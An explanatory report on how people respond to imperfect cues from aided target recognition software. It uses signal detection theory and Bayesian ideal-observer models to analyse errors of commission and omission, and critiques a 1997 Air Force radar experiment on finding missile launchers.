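# Errors of commission and omission caused by imperfect cues in aided target recognition

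## What target cues do, and the two errors they can cause

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that marks or labels suspected targets for a person, who then decides what to do about each mark. Each mark is called a cue and can be a box, an arrow, a soft glow, a text label or a vibration against the skin. Visual cues may appear on a still picture, on live video or in a soldier's own view through a headset. Cues are sometimes wrong or missing. A false cue marks something that is not a target, and a person who accepts it as a target makes an error of commission. A cue miss is a real target that the software leaves unmarked, and a person who fails to report that target makes an error of omission.

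Aided target recognition includes a person largely because the cues are imperfect. A 1997 US Air Force report on radar imagery by See, Davis and Kuperman, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, described full automation as the usual long-term goal, but one that was out of reach because the algorithms could not cope with unpredictable backgrounds or with the many angles at which a vehicle might be parked. Object detectors have improved a great deal since then, but *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) describes target classifiers that still perform poorly in complex settings that their training data did not capture.

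Imagery analysts see these cues at a desk. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, applied object detection to drone video that was arriving faster than people could watch it. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), credits Maven with moving analysts from exhaustive scanning to supervising detections, but says most American imagery work is still manual. A cue can be only a few steps from a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes command software that shows computer-vision detections and also lets its user order a strike.

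Gunners get their cues inside a vehicle. Chen and Terrence, in a US Army Research Laboratory report, simulated a gunner who also had to operate robots and who received cues by sight and touch. More recently, Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) described BAE Systems preparing target recognition on armoured vehicles for Army exercises. The equipment for soldiers on foot is newer. Lafontaine (2025), in the Army news article *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes small drones that search an area and send detections to a squad's handheld display. The programme's lead said then that the Army had not yet fielded aided target recognition. Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, reported that two contractors are developing eyewear for infantry and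 that one has delivered 70 prototypes of smart glasses.

### From sensor image to mark

The system that See and colleagues worked with starts with a radar picture of the ground. A constant-false-alarm-rate detector compares each point with its surroundings, so that a bright treeline does not set off more alarms than a dark field, and produces a second picture of the same size in which every point has a score. The user sets a threshold, and a clustering routine groups the points above it into regions of interest. A classifier should then sort the regions by type, but the developers lacked the imagery to train it, so the researchers drew their cue boxes around the unclassified regions.

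Using one threshold across all the flights gave between 0 and 51 regions per picture. The researchers kept the four regions with the highest scores, which is itself a kind of threshold that varies from picture to picture.

Current systems replace most of this chain with a neural network trained on labelled examples, but they keep the last step. The network proposes boxes, each with an output probability, and the software displays those whose probability passes a confidence threshold, as in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019). *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), a US Army study, describes an opaque coloured box as the typical mark and a soft highlight around the object as a less conspicuous alternative. A plain mark of either kind doesn't show the score, so an object that barely passed looks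 the same as one that passed easily. Showing the score would not be enough, since someone still has to know what to do with it, and Pierson notes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty.

Changing the threshold trades one cue error for the other. Suppose a detector gives these scores to four objects: 0.92 for a tank in the open, 0.60 for a burnt-out wreck, 0.45 for a tank under trees and 0.20 for a boulder. With the threshold at 0.70, the software marks only the tank in the open, so the tank under trees is a cue miss. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 makes the software mark both tanks, but also the wreck. No threshold would mark both tanks without the wreck, because the wreck scored higher than the tank under trees. Only a detector that better separates the scores of tanks from those of wrecks can reduce both errors together.

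Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, make the general point that a lower threshold raises the rates of both true and false detections. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. *Enhancing Evaluation Methods for Infrared Small-Target Detection in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) compares detectors this way, by how many targets each finds at the same false-alarm rate. The choice of threshold depends on two things the curve does not show: how serious each type of error is, and prevalence, the share of images or places that contain a target.

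The phrase "90 per cent reliable" is ambiguous. It could refer to the share of targets that get a cue, the share of cues that are right, or the share of all trials on which the software gave the correct output. A detector that marks nine targets in ten can still put half its marks on rocks. The share of cued objects that are targets is the cue's predictive value, and it falls when targets are rare.

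### Where the errors sit

Crossing what the software did with what the person did gives the following outcomes.

| Cue outcome | What is there | Person reports a target | Person reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cue | A target, marked | Hit | Miss in spite of the cue |
| False cue | A non-target, marked | **Error of commission** | Correct rejection of the cue |
| Cue miss | A target, unmarked | Hit without help | **Error of omission** |
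| Correct silence | A non-target, unmarked | False alarm without a cue | Correct rejection |
| Cue on the wrong spot | A target in one place, the mark in another | Reports the marked place: **error of commission**, plus **omission** if the real target goes unreported. Reports the real target only: hit | **Error of omission** |

People can also make two mistakes that are neither commission nor omission errors. They can reject a correct cue, or report a target in an unmarked bush where there is none. A study that reports only commission and omission errors can therefore miss part of the change in performance.

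The bottom row shows a false cue and a cue miss in the same scene. It is listed separately because its scoring depends on the task. If the question is only whether the picture contains a target, a person who accepts the misplaced box answers "yes" and is credited with a hit. If the person must also point to the target, the same response counts as wrong. See and colleagues therefore treat a correct localisation as both a correct detection and a correct choice of place.

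What counts as a target also depends on the mission. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) quotes the commander of the Army's 4th Infantry Division on a week of training models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles that soldiers shoot at on a range. A mark on a hulk was a correct cue in that exercise but would be a false one on a battlefield full of wrecks. Responses can also differ in their consequences. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the positive response is to engage, so an error of commission would be an attack on a non-target, not just a mistaken report.

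### Errors the cue caused, and errors that would have happened anyway

The table classifies errors by outcome, not by cause. People overlook targets and misidentify trucks even without software, so an omission in the table may have nothing to do with the missing cue.

*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's final report to NASA on cockpit automation, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem *because* the aid failed to detect it. This definition requires the aid to have caused the miss. To test whether it did, Skitka compared how often a group with an automated monitor and an unaided baseline group missed the same events. In target recognition, the cleanest baseline comes from testing the same people on the same or equivalent material without cues. See and colleagues, for example, showed every picture twice, once with boxes and once without.

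Suppose crews with cues overlook 40 of 100 targets that the software left unmarked, and the same crews overlook 30 of the same targets without cues. The cues then cause a net increase of ten missed targets. Nobody can tell which ten, because the comparison is between rates, not individual mistakes.

Comparing the same targets with and without the aid matters because the targets that software fails to mark are often faint or half-hidden, and people find those hard too. Comparing marked and unmarked targets within the aided condition will therefore tend to overstate the harm the cue causes.

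Skitka argued that commission errors need no such comparison, since they are logically possible only when there is an aid. That holds in a cockpit, where the error is following a wrong instruction from the aid, but it applies poorly to target recognition. The Air Force pictures included a German truck, placed there because its size, number of axles and engine position resembled those of the Scud missile launcher that observers were looking for. An observer could mistake that truck for the launcher with or without a box around it. To find out how many of these mistakes the box added, researchers also have to count the ones observers make without it.

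### Measuring sensitivity and willingness separately

Counting errors leaves an ambiguity. A person who starts reporting more targets with cues may be seeing better, or may simply be readier to say "target". Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, separates the two. It starts from two proportions:

- the hit rate, H, is the share of targets that the person reports as targets;
- the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of non-targets that the person reports as targets.

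The function z turns each proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, higher proportions become positive and lower ones negative. Then

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d', is how well the person separates targets from non-targets, whatever their willingness to say "target". At zero they cannot separate them at all. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person requires first. A positive c means caution and a negative c means readiness to report. (See and colleagues print both formulas with the signs reversed, because their z runs in the opposite direction.)

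A hypothetical observer looks at 50 targets and 50 non-targets without cues, and reports 40 of the targets and 5 of the non-targets. H is 0.80 and FA is 0.10, with z values of 0.84 and −1.28, so d' is 2.12 and c is 0.22. With cues, the observer reports 45 targets and 10 non-targets. H is now 0.90 and FA is 0.20, with z values of 1.28 and −0.84, so d' is still 2.12 but c has dropped to −0.22. The cues led to five more hits, which would look like a success if only hits were counted. But the observer is no better at telling targets from non-targets, only more willing to report a target.

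The false-alarm rate is hard to calculate for real scenes because nobody can count all the places without a target. Researchers therefore score whole pictures or a fixed set of candidate objects. If every picture contains a target, they can estimate d' from how often people choose the right place and how many places they could choose from. Values of d' from these different tasks are not directly comparable.

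### How people treat marks and silence

Compliance means acting on a cue when it appears, and reliance means assuming there is no target when no cue appears. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, treat these as two responses to the same alerting system and ask how independent they are. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance leads to errors of omission. The detector's threshold affects both responses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* links a threshold that produces many false alarms to the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding the alert. By the same logic, a system that often fails to cue real targets should teach people to keep looking for themselves.

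Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that this bias results in both omission and commission errors when aids are imperfect.

Attentional tunnelling occurs when a cue or display holds a person's attention so that they miss other events in the scene. Wickens (2005), in *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, reviewed evidence linking it to conditions including head-up displays and compelling three-dimensional displays. It is easy to confuse with reliance on the cue because both lead to overlooked targets, which are scored as omissions. A soldier who relies on the cue has judged the unmarked treeline to be empty, whereas a soldier whose attention has tunnelled never considered it. A warning that the software misses targets might help the first soldier but do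 little for the second.

### Why a good cue can leave a crew worse off

Developers usually test the software by itself, comparing its marks with the truth. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions one such test, a pilot programme to accredit computer-vision models for robustness and reliability. These tests are necessary, but they measure the accuracy of the cues, not how well a crew performs with them. Signal detection theory does not guarantee that a person with an aid will outperform a person alone, although BAE's chief technology officer for intelligence solutions told Breaking Defense that the human-machine team "always wins" in tests of soldiers with and without target recognition. Meyer and Kuchar show that even an aid that carries real information can pull performance below what a more sensitive user would achieve alone, if that user gives the aid the wrong weight.

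A cue can help one crew and hurt another even though its component score is the same in both vehicles. For example, a cue might mark 80 of 100 targets for two crews who would each find 85 without it. Both accept every correct mark. The first crew also searches the unmarked ground and finds half of the remaining 20 targets, for a total of 90, five more than without the cue. The second looks only where the marks are and finds 80, five fewer.

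## What signal detection models predict for a person with an imperfect cue

The crew that searched only the marked places found fewer targets than it would have found without the marks. But the absence of a mark is also information, and a person who uses it well will need stronger evidence to decide that a target is on unmarked ground than they would without the software. Signal detection theory gives the size of this difference for an ideal observer, a hypothetical person who knows how common targets are, how often the cue is right and how serious each error is, and combines all of that with what they see. Real crews know none of these figures exactly, but their decisions can be compared with the ideal observer's.

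### What a cue does to the odds

Before looking, the observer has some odds that a place holds a target. Bayes' rule updates them:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio of the cue

The likelihood ratio for a mark is the share of targets that the software marks divided by the share of non-targets that it marks. The ratio for the absence of a mark is the share of targets that the software leaves unmarked divided by the share of non-targets that it leaves unmarked.

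In an invented example, an image has 1,000 locations where a vehicle could stand, and 20 of them hold targets. The software marks 90% of targets and 5% of non-targets, which gives 18 true cues and 49 false ones. The predictive value of a mark is 18 out of 67, or 27%. A mark is 18 times as likely on a target as on a non-target, so it raises the odds that a location holds a target from 1:49 to 18:49. Of the 933 unmarked locations, only two (about 0.2%) hold targets.

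If half of the 1,000 locations hold targets instead, the same software makes 450 true cues and 25 false ones, so its predictive value is 95%. A test on images with many targets will therefore make the cues look far more trustworthy than they will be in a search for a few vehicles. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that well over half the alerts from some conflict detectors in air traffic control may be false. Dangerous events are rare there, and designers set thresholds low because they consider misses the worse error.

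A mark with a predictive value of 27% is still useful, because the person also looks. Suppose that someone working without cues would report 75% of the targets and 5% of the non-targets. If their errors are independent of the software's, an object they think is a target really is one 85% of the time at a marked location, but only 3% of the time at an unmarked one. The person's eyesight is the same in both places, but the unmarked ground contains 931 non-targets and only two targets.

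*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same effect. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the software each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, one flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5% and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%.

### How much evidence to require

The ideal observer reports a target when what they see favours "target" strongly enough. Meyer and Kuchar give the standard formula for the best threshold:

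β* = [(1 − p) / p] × U

Here β is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the visual evidence would be from a target than from a non-target. The prevalence of targets is p. U is how much worse a false alarm is than a correct rejection, divided by how much worse a miss is than a hit. The threshold rises when targets are rarer and falls when misses are more serious.

Once the cue is known, the threshold splits in two:

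- at a marked place, β* × (share of non-targets marked / share of targets marked)
- at an unmarked place, β* × (share of non-targets unmarked / share of targets unmarked)

Suppose that a miss in the invented image is 16 times as bad as a false report. Without cues, the observer should report an object when the evidence is at least about 3 times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. With cues, this threshold rises to 29 at an unmarked location and drops to 0.17 at a marked one, so the observer should report a marked object even if the evidence is almost six times as likely to come from a non-target.

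The two thresholds differ by a factor of 171. This factor depends only on the software's hit and false-cue rates, not on target prevalence, how serious each kind of error is, or the person's eyesight. Researchers can therefore check whether people shift their threshold far enough without knowing how serious they consider each kind of error.

To turn thresholds into error rates, divide the natural logarithm of β by d', which gives the criterion c. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment on decision aids, sets out the rest:

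aided hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c₊) × h + Φ(d'/2 − c₋) × (1 − h)

In this formula, h is the software's hit rate, c₊ and c₋ are the criteria with and without a mark, and Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The formula for the aided false-alarm rate is the same, except that −d'/2 replaces d'/2 and the software's false-cue rate replaces h.

### Omissions that an ideal observer would make

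One benchmark for a team counts a target as found if either the person or the software finds it. In the example, the software misses 10% of targets and the person misses 25%. If those misses are independent, the team misses only 2.5% of targets and finds 97.5%.

Suppose instead that the person accepts 95% of the true cues but finds only 40% of the uncued targets. The team then finds 0.95 × 90% plus 0.40 × 10%, or 89.5% of the targets, slightly less than the software marks alone. If the person also accepts 30% of the false cues, about 15 false targets get through. This looks like a clear case of relying too much on the cue, since the person would have found 75% of the targets unaided.

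But an ideal observer with the same eyesight and the same 16-to-1 penalties would behave almost the same way. They would accept 97% of the true cues and 35% of the false ones, and find only 38% of the uncued targets. The table compares the strategies, with penalties in units of one false report.

| Strategy | Targets found, of 20 | False reports | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 15.0 | 49 | 129 |
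| Accept every mark and nothing else | 18.0 | 49 | 81 |
| Report whatever either one finds | 19.5 | 96 | 104 |
| Accept 95% of true and 30% of false cues, find 40% of uncued targets | 17.9 | 19 | 52 |
| Ideal observer | 18.3 | 21 | 49 |

(The fourth row includes four false reports on unmarked ground, the same number as the ideal observer makes there.)

The 97.5% team finds the most targets but makes 96 false reports, and with errors weighted as they are here, it would do better to copy the software. The 89.5% team is close to the best anyone could do. The person on that team contributes mainly by rejecting 34 of the 49 false cues, which would not show up in a count of targets found.

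Using a cue rationally leads to some omissions. The drop from 75% of targets found to 38% at unmarked places is an effect of the cue, and a comparison with the unaided baseline would rightly include it, but it isn't a mistake. Excess omissions are those beyond what the ideal observer would make with the same eyesight, prevalence, cue and penalties for errors. If the person found only 20% of the uncued targets, about 18 percentage points of their miss rate would be excess. Similarly, the rational rate of accepting false cues here is 35%, so a person who accepted 60% would have an excess commission rate of 25 percentage points.

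Whether a person misses too many uncued targets depends heavily on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss were 160 times as bad, the ideal observer would find 76% of the uncued targets, and finding 40% would be a serious failure. If participants aren't told how bad each error is, an experiment can show that cues increased omissions, but it can't show that the participants were wrong to let this happen.

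### How much a cue can add

Meyer and Kuchar asked how good the combination of a person and a yes-or-no aid could possibly get. For each pairing of sensitivities, they computed the person's best pair of thresholds, then varied the aid's own threshold until the team's d' stopped improving. Some of their results, for a person whose d' is 1:

| Aid's d' | Best possible team d' |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1.08 |
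| 1 | about 1.3 |
| 2 | about 2.06 |

The gain over the better of the two is largest when they are about equally good. A much weaker aid has little to tell the person, and a much stronger one has little to learn from them. Even equal partners gain less than they could. If the aid passed on its full score instead of a yes or no, a person and an aid that both have a d' of 1 could reach 1.41 instead of 1.3. For quick estimates, the authors fitted an approximation:

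team d' ≈ √(d'ₚ² + d'ₐ² − 0.3 d'ₚ d'ₐ)

where the subscripts stand for person and aid.

These figures are upper limits because they assume that the person shifts their threshold by exactly the right amount. Meyer and Kuchar then let the shift be too small or too large. Someone who doesn't shift at all performs as they would alone, and someone who shifts enormously copies the aid. If the aid is half as sensitive as the person, too much trust makes the team perform worse than the person would alone, because the person is copying a worse detector. Too little trust in a weak aid barely lowers performance. If the aid is three times as sensitive as the person, too little trust is the danger, because it makes the team perform worse than the aid would alone. The risk is lowest when the person and the aid are about equally sensitive, since neither extreme then makes the team much worse than either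 one working alone.

The same target recognition software could therefore improve novices' performance and worsen experts'. If crews carry over the trust they learned elsewhere, over-trust does the most damage where the detector performs worst, such as on terrain missing from its training data.

### How efficiently people use aids

In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people usually moved their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, which is called "sluggish beta". However, they trusted worthless or nearly worthless aids too much. Wickens and Colcombe put the turning point at about 75% reliability across all trials. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

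Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much of an aid's value people lose. In three experiments with 36 to 40 participants each, people judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue, with or without an aid that was right on 93% of trials. Without the aid, they scored about 82% hits and 14% false alarms. With it, they reached about 90% hits and 8 to 10% false alarms. Repeating the aid's answer on every trial would have given them 93% hits and 7% false alarms.

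The team's d' was about 0.7 below that of the ideal yes-or-no strategy. It was closest to the d' people would achieve by deferring to the aid on a random 93% of trials and using their own judgment on the rest. They probably weren't following that rule, because the thresholds they used for each answer from the aid were much less extreme than it would produce. Neither showing a number for the strength of the aid's evidence nor awarding points for correct answers made a detectable difference.

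Participants did worse on the search task in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021), where they looked for a knife in X-ray images of bags, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Their performance was closest to the least efficient strategy the researchers considered, deferring to the aid half the time. Changing how often knives were present, or whether the aid's response appeared before the image, made little difference.

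The most recent of these experiments, *Leaving money on the table* (2025), varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task across 127 people. Participants always fell short of the ideal, and the shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and the task hardest, which is when an aid can help most. Apparently, people don't increase their dependence on an aid enough when the aid is better or the task is harder.

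Two habits may explain this shortfall. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, fitted competing models to people's answers in a task with numerical readings. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their threshold too little on some trials and hand the decision to the aid on others. The difference would matter for commission errors, because a person who has shifted their threshold still looks and can reject a false cue on an obvious rock, whereas a person who has handed over the decision would accept it.

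Studies usually find that people underuse a good aid when they have one image to judge. Underuse predicts that they will miss fewer targets at unmarked places than the ideal observer would, but more at marked ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that people defer too much to machines, but both can be true, because the same person can trust a good aid too little and a bad one too much. The dot task also required no search, so a cue couldn't draw people's eyes away from anything.

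### When person and software miss the same targets

In the dot experiments, a random number generator produced the aid's errors, so an image that was hard for people was no harder for the aid. Real software processes the same scene the crew sees, often through the same sensor, and a tank under trees is hard for both. Of the assumptions in the calculations so far, the independence of the aid's errors from the person's matters most and is least likely to hold.

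Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote down the correction while studying software that marks possible cancers on mammograms:

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(person misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the software also tend to be hard for the person. Suppose half the targets in the invented image are easy and half are hard. The software misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the person alone misses 5% and 45%. The average miss rates are still 10% and 25%, but the share of targets that both miss rises from 2.5% to 4.1%. A team that reports whatever either one finds would therefore find 95.9% of targets instead of 97.5%. If the person missed every target that the software missed, the team would find 90%, the same as the software alone.

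Nine-tenths of the unmarked targets in this version are hard ones. A person who ignored the cues would find 59% of them, compared with 75% of all targets. If the person with cues finds 40% of the unmarked targets, then 16 points of the apparent 35-point drop occur because those targets are harder, and only 19 are due to the cue. A researcher who compared the 40% with the person's overall score would estimate the cue's harm at nearly twice its true size.

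Covariance can also be negative. Strigini and colleagues point out that an aid especially good at the cases people find hardest could be very useful even if it were much worse at most others. A detector using a thermal camera might complement a gunner using a daylight sight in this way. Ranking detectors by solo accuracy would not show that advantage.

Two models from 2026 deal with people who don't realise that they and the software share evidence. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the fraction of the software's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap counts the shared part twice. For example, a gunner may mistake a burnt-out wreck for a tank because of its outline, then take the software's mark as independent confirmation when the same outline triggered it. When the overlap is above one half, a weak aid makes such a person perform worse than they would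 alone, and only a sufficiently strong aid helps. If the overlap is two-thirds and the person's evidence is as precise as their prior knowledge, the aid has to be at least about two-thirds as precise as the person to help. The model is about estimating a quantity, not deciding yes or no, so the exact figures don't carry over to target detection.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the idea to yes-or-no decisions and add a discount for distrust, which offers some protection. If a person gives the aid full weight and ignores the overlap, a more capable aid can reduce accuracy once the overlap passes 50%. In their data, 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from a language model gave the aid only about a quarter of the weight it warranted. At that level of trust, a more capable aid can reduce accuracy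 only once the overlap reaches about 86%. Small threshold shifts may therefore be less of a mistake than the dot experiments suggest, since those experiments removed the overlap that would justify some caution.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that when the correlation between the human's errors and the AI's errors is above a critical value, no rule for combining their answers and confidence ratings can beat the better partner. Their simple formula for the critical value applies only when both partners are barely better than chance, so it cannot be used to calculate the value for a good detector and a trained crew.

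Independence can also fail even when all targets are equally hard. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls the usual assumption an idealised setting in which neither party has seen the other's output when forming a judgement. A soldier with a box in their view sees the box before looking properly at the object. Strigini and colleagues had the same problem with mammograms. Readers were supposed to read the film first and consult the marks afterwards, but they may not always have done so. The researchers therefore stopped multiplying separate miss rates and instead split the reader's misses by whether the software had succeeded or failed. The 89.5% figure comes from that kind of calculation, which needs data from people using the actual aid.

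Other assumptions are also doubtful. Meyer and Kuchar treat the person's d' as the same with and without an alert, but they cite evidence that people may examine an alerted event more carefully. If people also examine unmarked ground less carefully, d' falls there, and a change in threshold no longer fully explains the extra omissions. Some of those omissions might still be reasonable for a crew with ten seconds to search a hillside, but the model leaves out time limits, so it can't be used to identify which. The analysis also treats events as independent over time, although vehicles often move in groups, so finding one tank should lower the threshold for its neighbours. Finally, it assigns an error the same penalty whatever the aid indicated, but a gunner may expect more blame for overruling a correct mark than for missing a target that the software also missed.

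## Still-image experiments: cue boxes on radar and infrared pictures

With still pictures, researchers can easily collect an unaided baseline, and they can also take the cues from a real detector, whose errors may be correlated with a person's. In their Air Force experiment on finding a Scud missile launcher in radar images, See, Davis and Kuperman (1997) did both.

### Finding a launcher among four boxes

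Twelve volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base searched green pictures on a monitor set up to resemble an aircraft radar display. None had operational experience with radar, but nine had taken part in earlier studies with this kind of imagery. The pictures came from test flights in Florida in 1995. At each of three sites, the Air Force had parked the launcher, the German truck that resembled it and a Soviet communications van, generally within 150 feet of one another.

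The three sites differed in clutter. The "open" site was a level field of grass and sand. At the "treeline" site, the vehicles stood on a road beside trees 30 to 40 feet high. The "sparse" site was the most cluttered despite its name, because its bushes and scattered pines filled the picture with bright returns and shadows. Foliage did not hide the vehicles at any site, but the launcher was only about ten pixels long in a picture 480 pixels wide.

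Each observer saw 180 pictures with four white boxes and the same 180 without, in separate blocks. They clicked on the object they thought was the launcher, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A click within ten pixels of the launcher's centre counted as correct. Observers could switch the boxes off, and the researchers told them they could choose something outside the boxes.

The boxes came in three patterns, with 60 pictures of each (20 per site). In the first, all four boxes were on background. In the second, one was on the launcher, one on the truck and two on background. In the third, all three vehicles had a box and the fourth was on background. The software therefore marked the launcher in 67% of the pictures, but only 120 of its 720 boxes, or 17%, were on a launcher.

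Overall, the boxes made no difference to accuracy. Observers found the launcher 79% of the time both with and without them, d' was 1.8 both ways, and correct answers took about five and a half seconds both ways. Mean confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. The results for each pattern varied much more:

| Boxes | Open | Treeline | Sparse | All sites | Confidence | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
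| None shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Four on background | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| Launcher and truck, two on background | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| All three vehicles, one on background | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The boxes raised observers' confidence only on pictures where some of them were on vehicles. When all four were on background, confidence was not significantly different from what it was without boxes.

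The results are more worrying for the sparse site when boxes marked both the launcher and the truck. Observers found the launcher in only 53% of those pictures, compared with 63% of the pictures from that site without boxes, yet their mean confidence was higher (4.3 versus 3.1). Perhaps the boxes led them to the two vehicles, which made them more confident, but didn't help them tell the launcher from the truck. If so, many of the wrong answers were errors of commission on the truck. See and colleagues don't report where the wrong clicks landed, so this is a guess.

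The best results came with boxes on all three vehicles. The launcher had a box in the second pattern too, so the difference must come from the other boxes or the pictures. See and colleagues suggest that people have more confidence in software when its false cues fall on vehicles rather than trees, but mean confidence was 4.7 with both patterns. Another possible explanation is that the briefing told observers to look for three bright returns close together. Three clustered boxes would show them that group at once, and they could then pick out the longest vehicle. That benefit would disappear if the launcher were parked alone.

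### Were the false boxes to blame?

See and colleagues concluded that people do worse when every cue is a false alarm than when they have no aid. Their evidence is the drop from 79% to 71%, or about five more missed launchers in 60 pictures.

But the two figures come from different sets of pictures. The 71% is for the 60 pictures on which the detector had missed every vehicle, whereas the 79% is for all 180. Every observer also saw those 60 pictures without boxes, so a fair comparison was possible, but the report doesn't break down the unaided scores by cue type. The false boxes lowered the detection rate by eight percentage points if observers found 79% of the launchers in those 60 pictures unaided, but didn't lower it at all if they found 71%.

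The odd results at the open site strongly suggest that the sets of pictures differed in difficulty. All 12 observers found the launcher every time when all four boxes were on background, compared with 95% for the site as a whole without boxes. Boxes on grass and sand are very unlikely to have helped them find it, so those pictures were probably easy. The pictures with boxes on all three vehicles may have been hard. If the unaided scores for the three sets were 100%, 99% and 86%, they would average 95%, and the boxes would have made little difference at the open site.

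The small variation between observers also suggests that nearly everyone erred on the same few pictures. If each observer had an independent 86% chance of finding the launcher on each of 20 trials, their scores would have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, but the actual figure was three. The experiment also repeated pictures. Its 180 trials used at most 98 different ones (87 originals and 11 mirror images), or about 11 for each combination of site and box pattern. One deceptive picture shown three times would be enough to lower a score to 85%.

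The radar's viewing angle might explain why some pictures were harder. The aircraft approached the vehicles from directions ranging from tail-on to head-on. In a later experiment without cues, See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), in *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, showed ten operators 1,560 simulated radar images, some with no launcher. They were worse at telling whether a launcher was present when the vehicles were head-on or tail-on to the radar, and when clutter was high. If the detector in the 1997 experiment also did worse at those angles, sorting the pictures by what it had marked would also have sorted them by how hard they were for people.

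The drops at the two cluttered sites were larger, from 80% to 61% at the treeline and from 63% to 51% at the sparse site. These are also the sites where the detector and people are most likely to have trouble with the same vehicles. Observers also slowed down. At the sparse site, correct answers took 14.5 seconds with four false boxes, compared with 8.6 seconds without boxes. They may have lost time checking the boxes, but hard pictures take longer anyway.

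Observers' scores on the false-box pictures at the sparse site varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points around the average of 51%. Some observers must have found most of the launchers and others very few. They may have differed in how much they trusted the boxes or in how well they could read difficult images. Their unaided scores on the same pictures would help to separate these explanations.

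The statistical evidence is inconclusive. The researchers decided to compare the box patterns with the unaided condition only after seeing the first results. The drop in correct answers was statistically significant, but the fall in d' from 1.8 to 1.6 was not, even though d' was calculated from the same answers. The calculation also assumed that observers were always choosing among three vehicles. Someone misled by a box on a bush was choosing among more than three objects, so d' may not be comparable across the patterns.

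The equal overall scores limit the possible effects. If false boxes lowered scores by eight points on 60 pictures, the boxes on the other 120 must have raised them by about four points on average. If the false boxes did no harm, the others did no good on average, and the 88% score came largely from easier pictures. The difference matters to a developer because a better detector should help immediately in the first case, but in the second, observers may have been getting little from the boxes.

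The design also linked the two types of error. Every picture contained the launcher and observers had to click somewhere, so a wrong click always left the launcher unreported. A wrong click on a box was also an error of commission. Observers couldn't answer "no launcher here", so the experiment couldn't measure whether the boxes made them more willing to report one.

### How many false cues can people tolerate?

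See and colleagues put only four boxes on each picture because earlier studies seemed to show that people could not tolerate more than four false cues. They reviewed those studies in their report and concluded that software helps most when it marks at least 70% of targets and adds no more than four false cues per image, but the evidence for the limit of four is thin.

See and colleagues summarise an experiment by Fulkerson (1980) in which observers searched radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions. The software always marked the real target, along with one, four or eight false cues. Only the version with one false cue produced a significant improvement over no cues. Performance with four did not differ significantly from performance with one, and Fulkerson took this to mean that up to four were acceptable. But performance with four was also not significantly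 better than with no cues, so the result doesn't establish that cueing still helps with four false cues. The experiment also couldn't test whether missed cues cause omissions, because the software marked every real target.

Fulkerson's observers also said that more than four false cues distracted them and that too few made them uneasy. They were most comfortable with a number in between, although only the version with one false cue had clearly helped them.

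Jauer and colleagues (1986) found a lower limit in a simulated radar mission, according to the 1997 review. The probability of correctly designating the target was 0.67 both without cues and with three false cues per image, 0.90 with one false cue, and 0.93 with no false cues. The difference between one and no false cues was not significant, so they recommended aiming for at most one. Their conditions ranged from a manual system with low-resolution radar to a cued system with higher resolution. Sharper images could therefore explain part of the improvement over manual search, but not the difference between one and three false cues if those conditions used the same radar.

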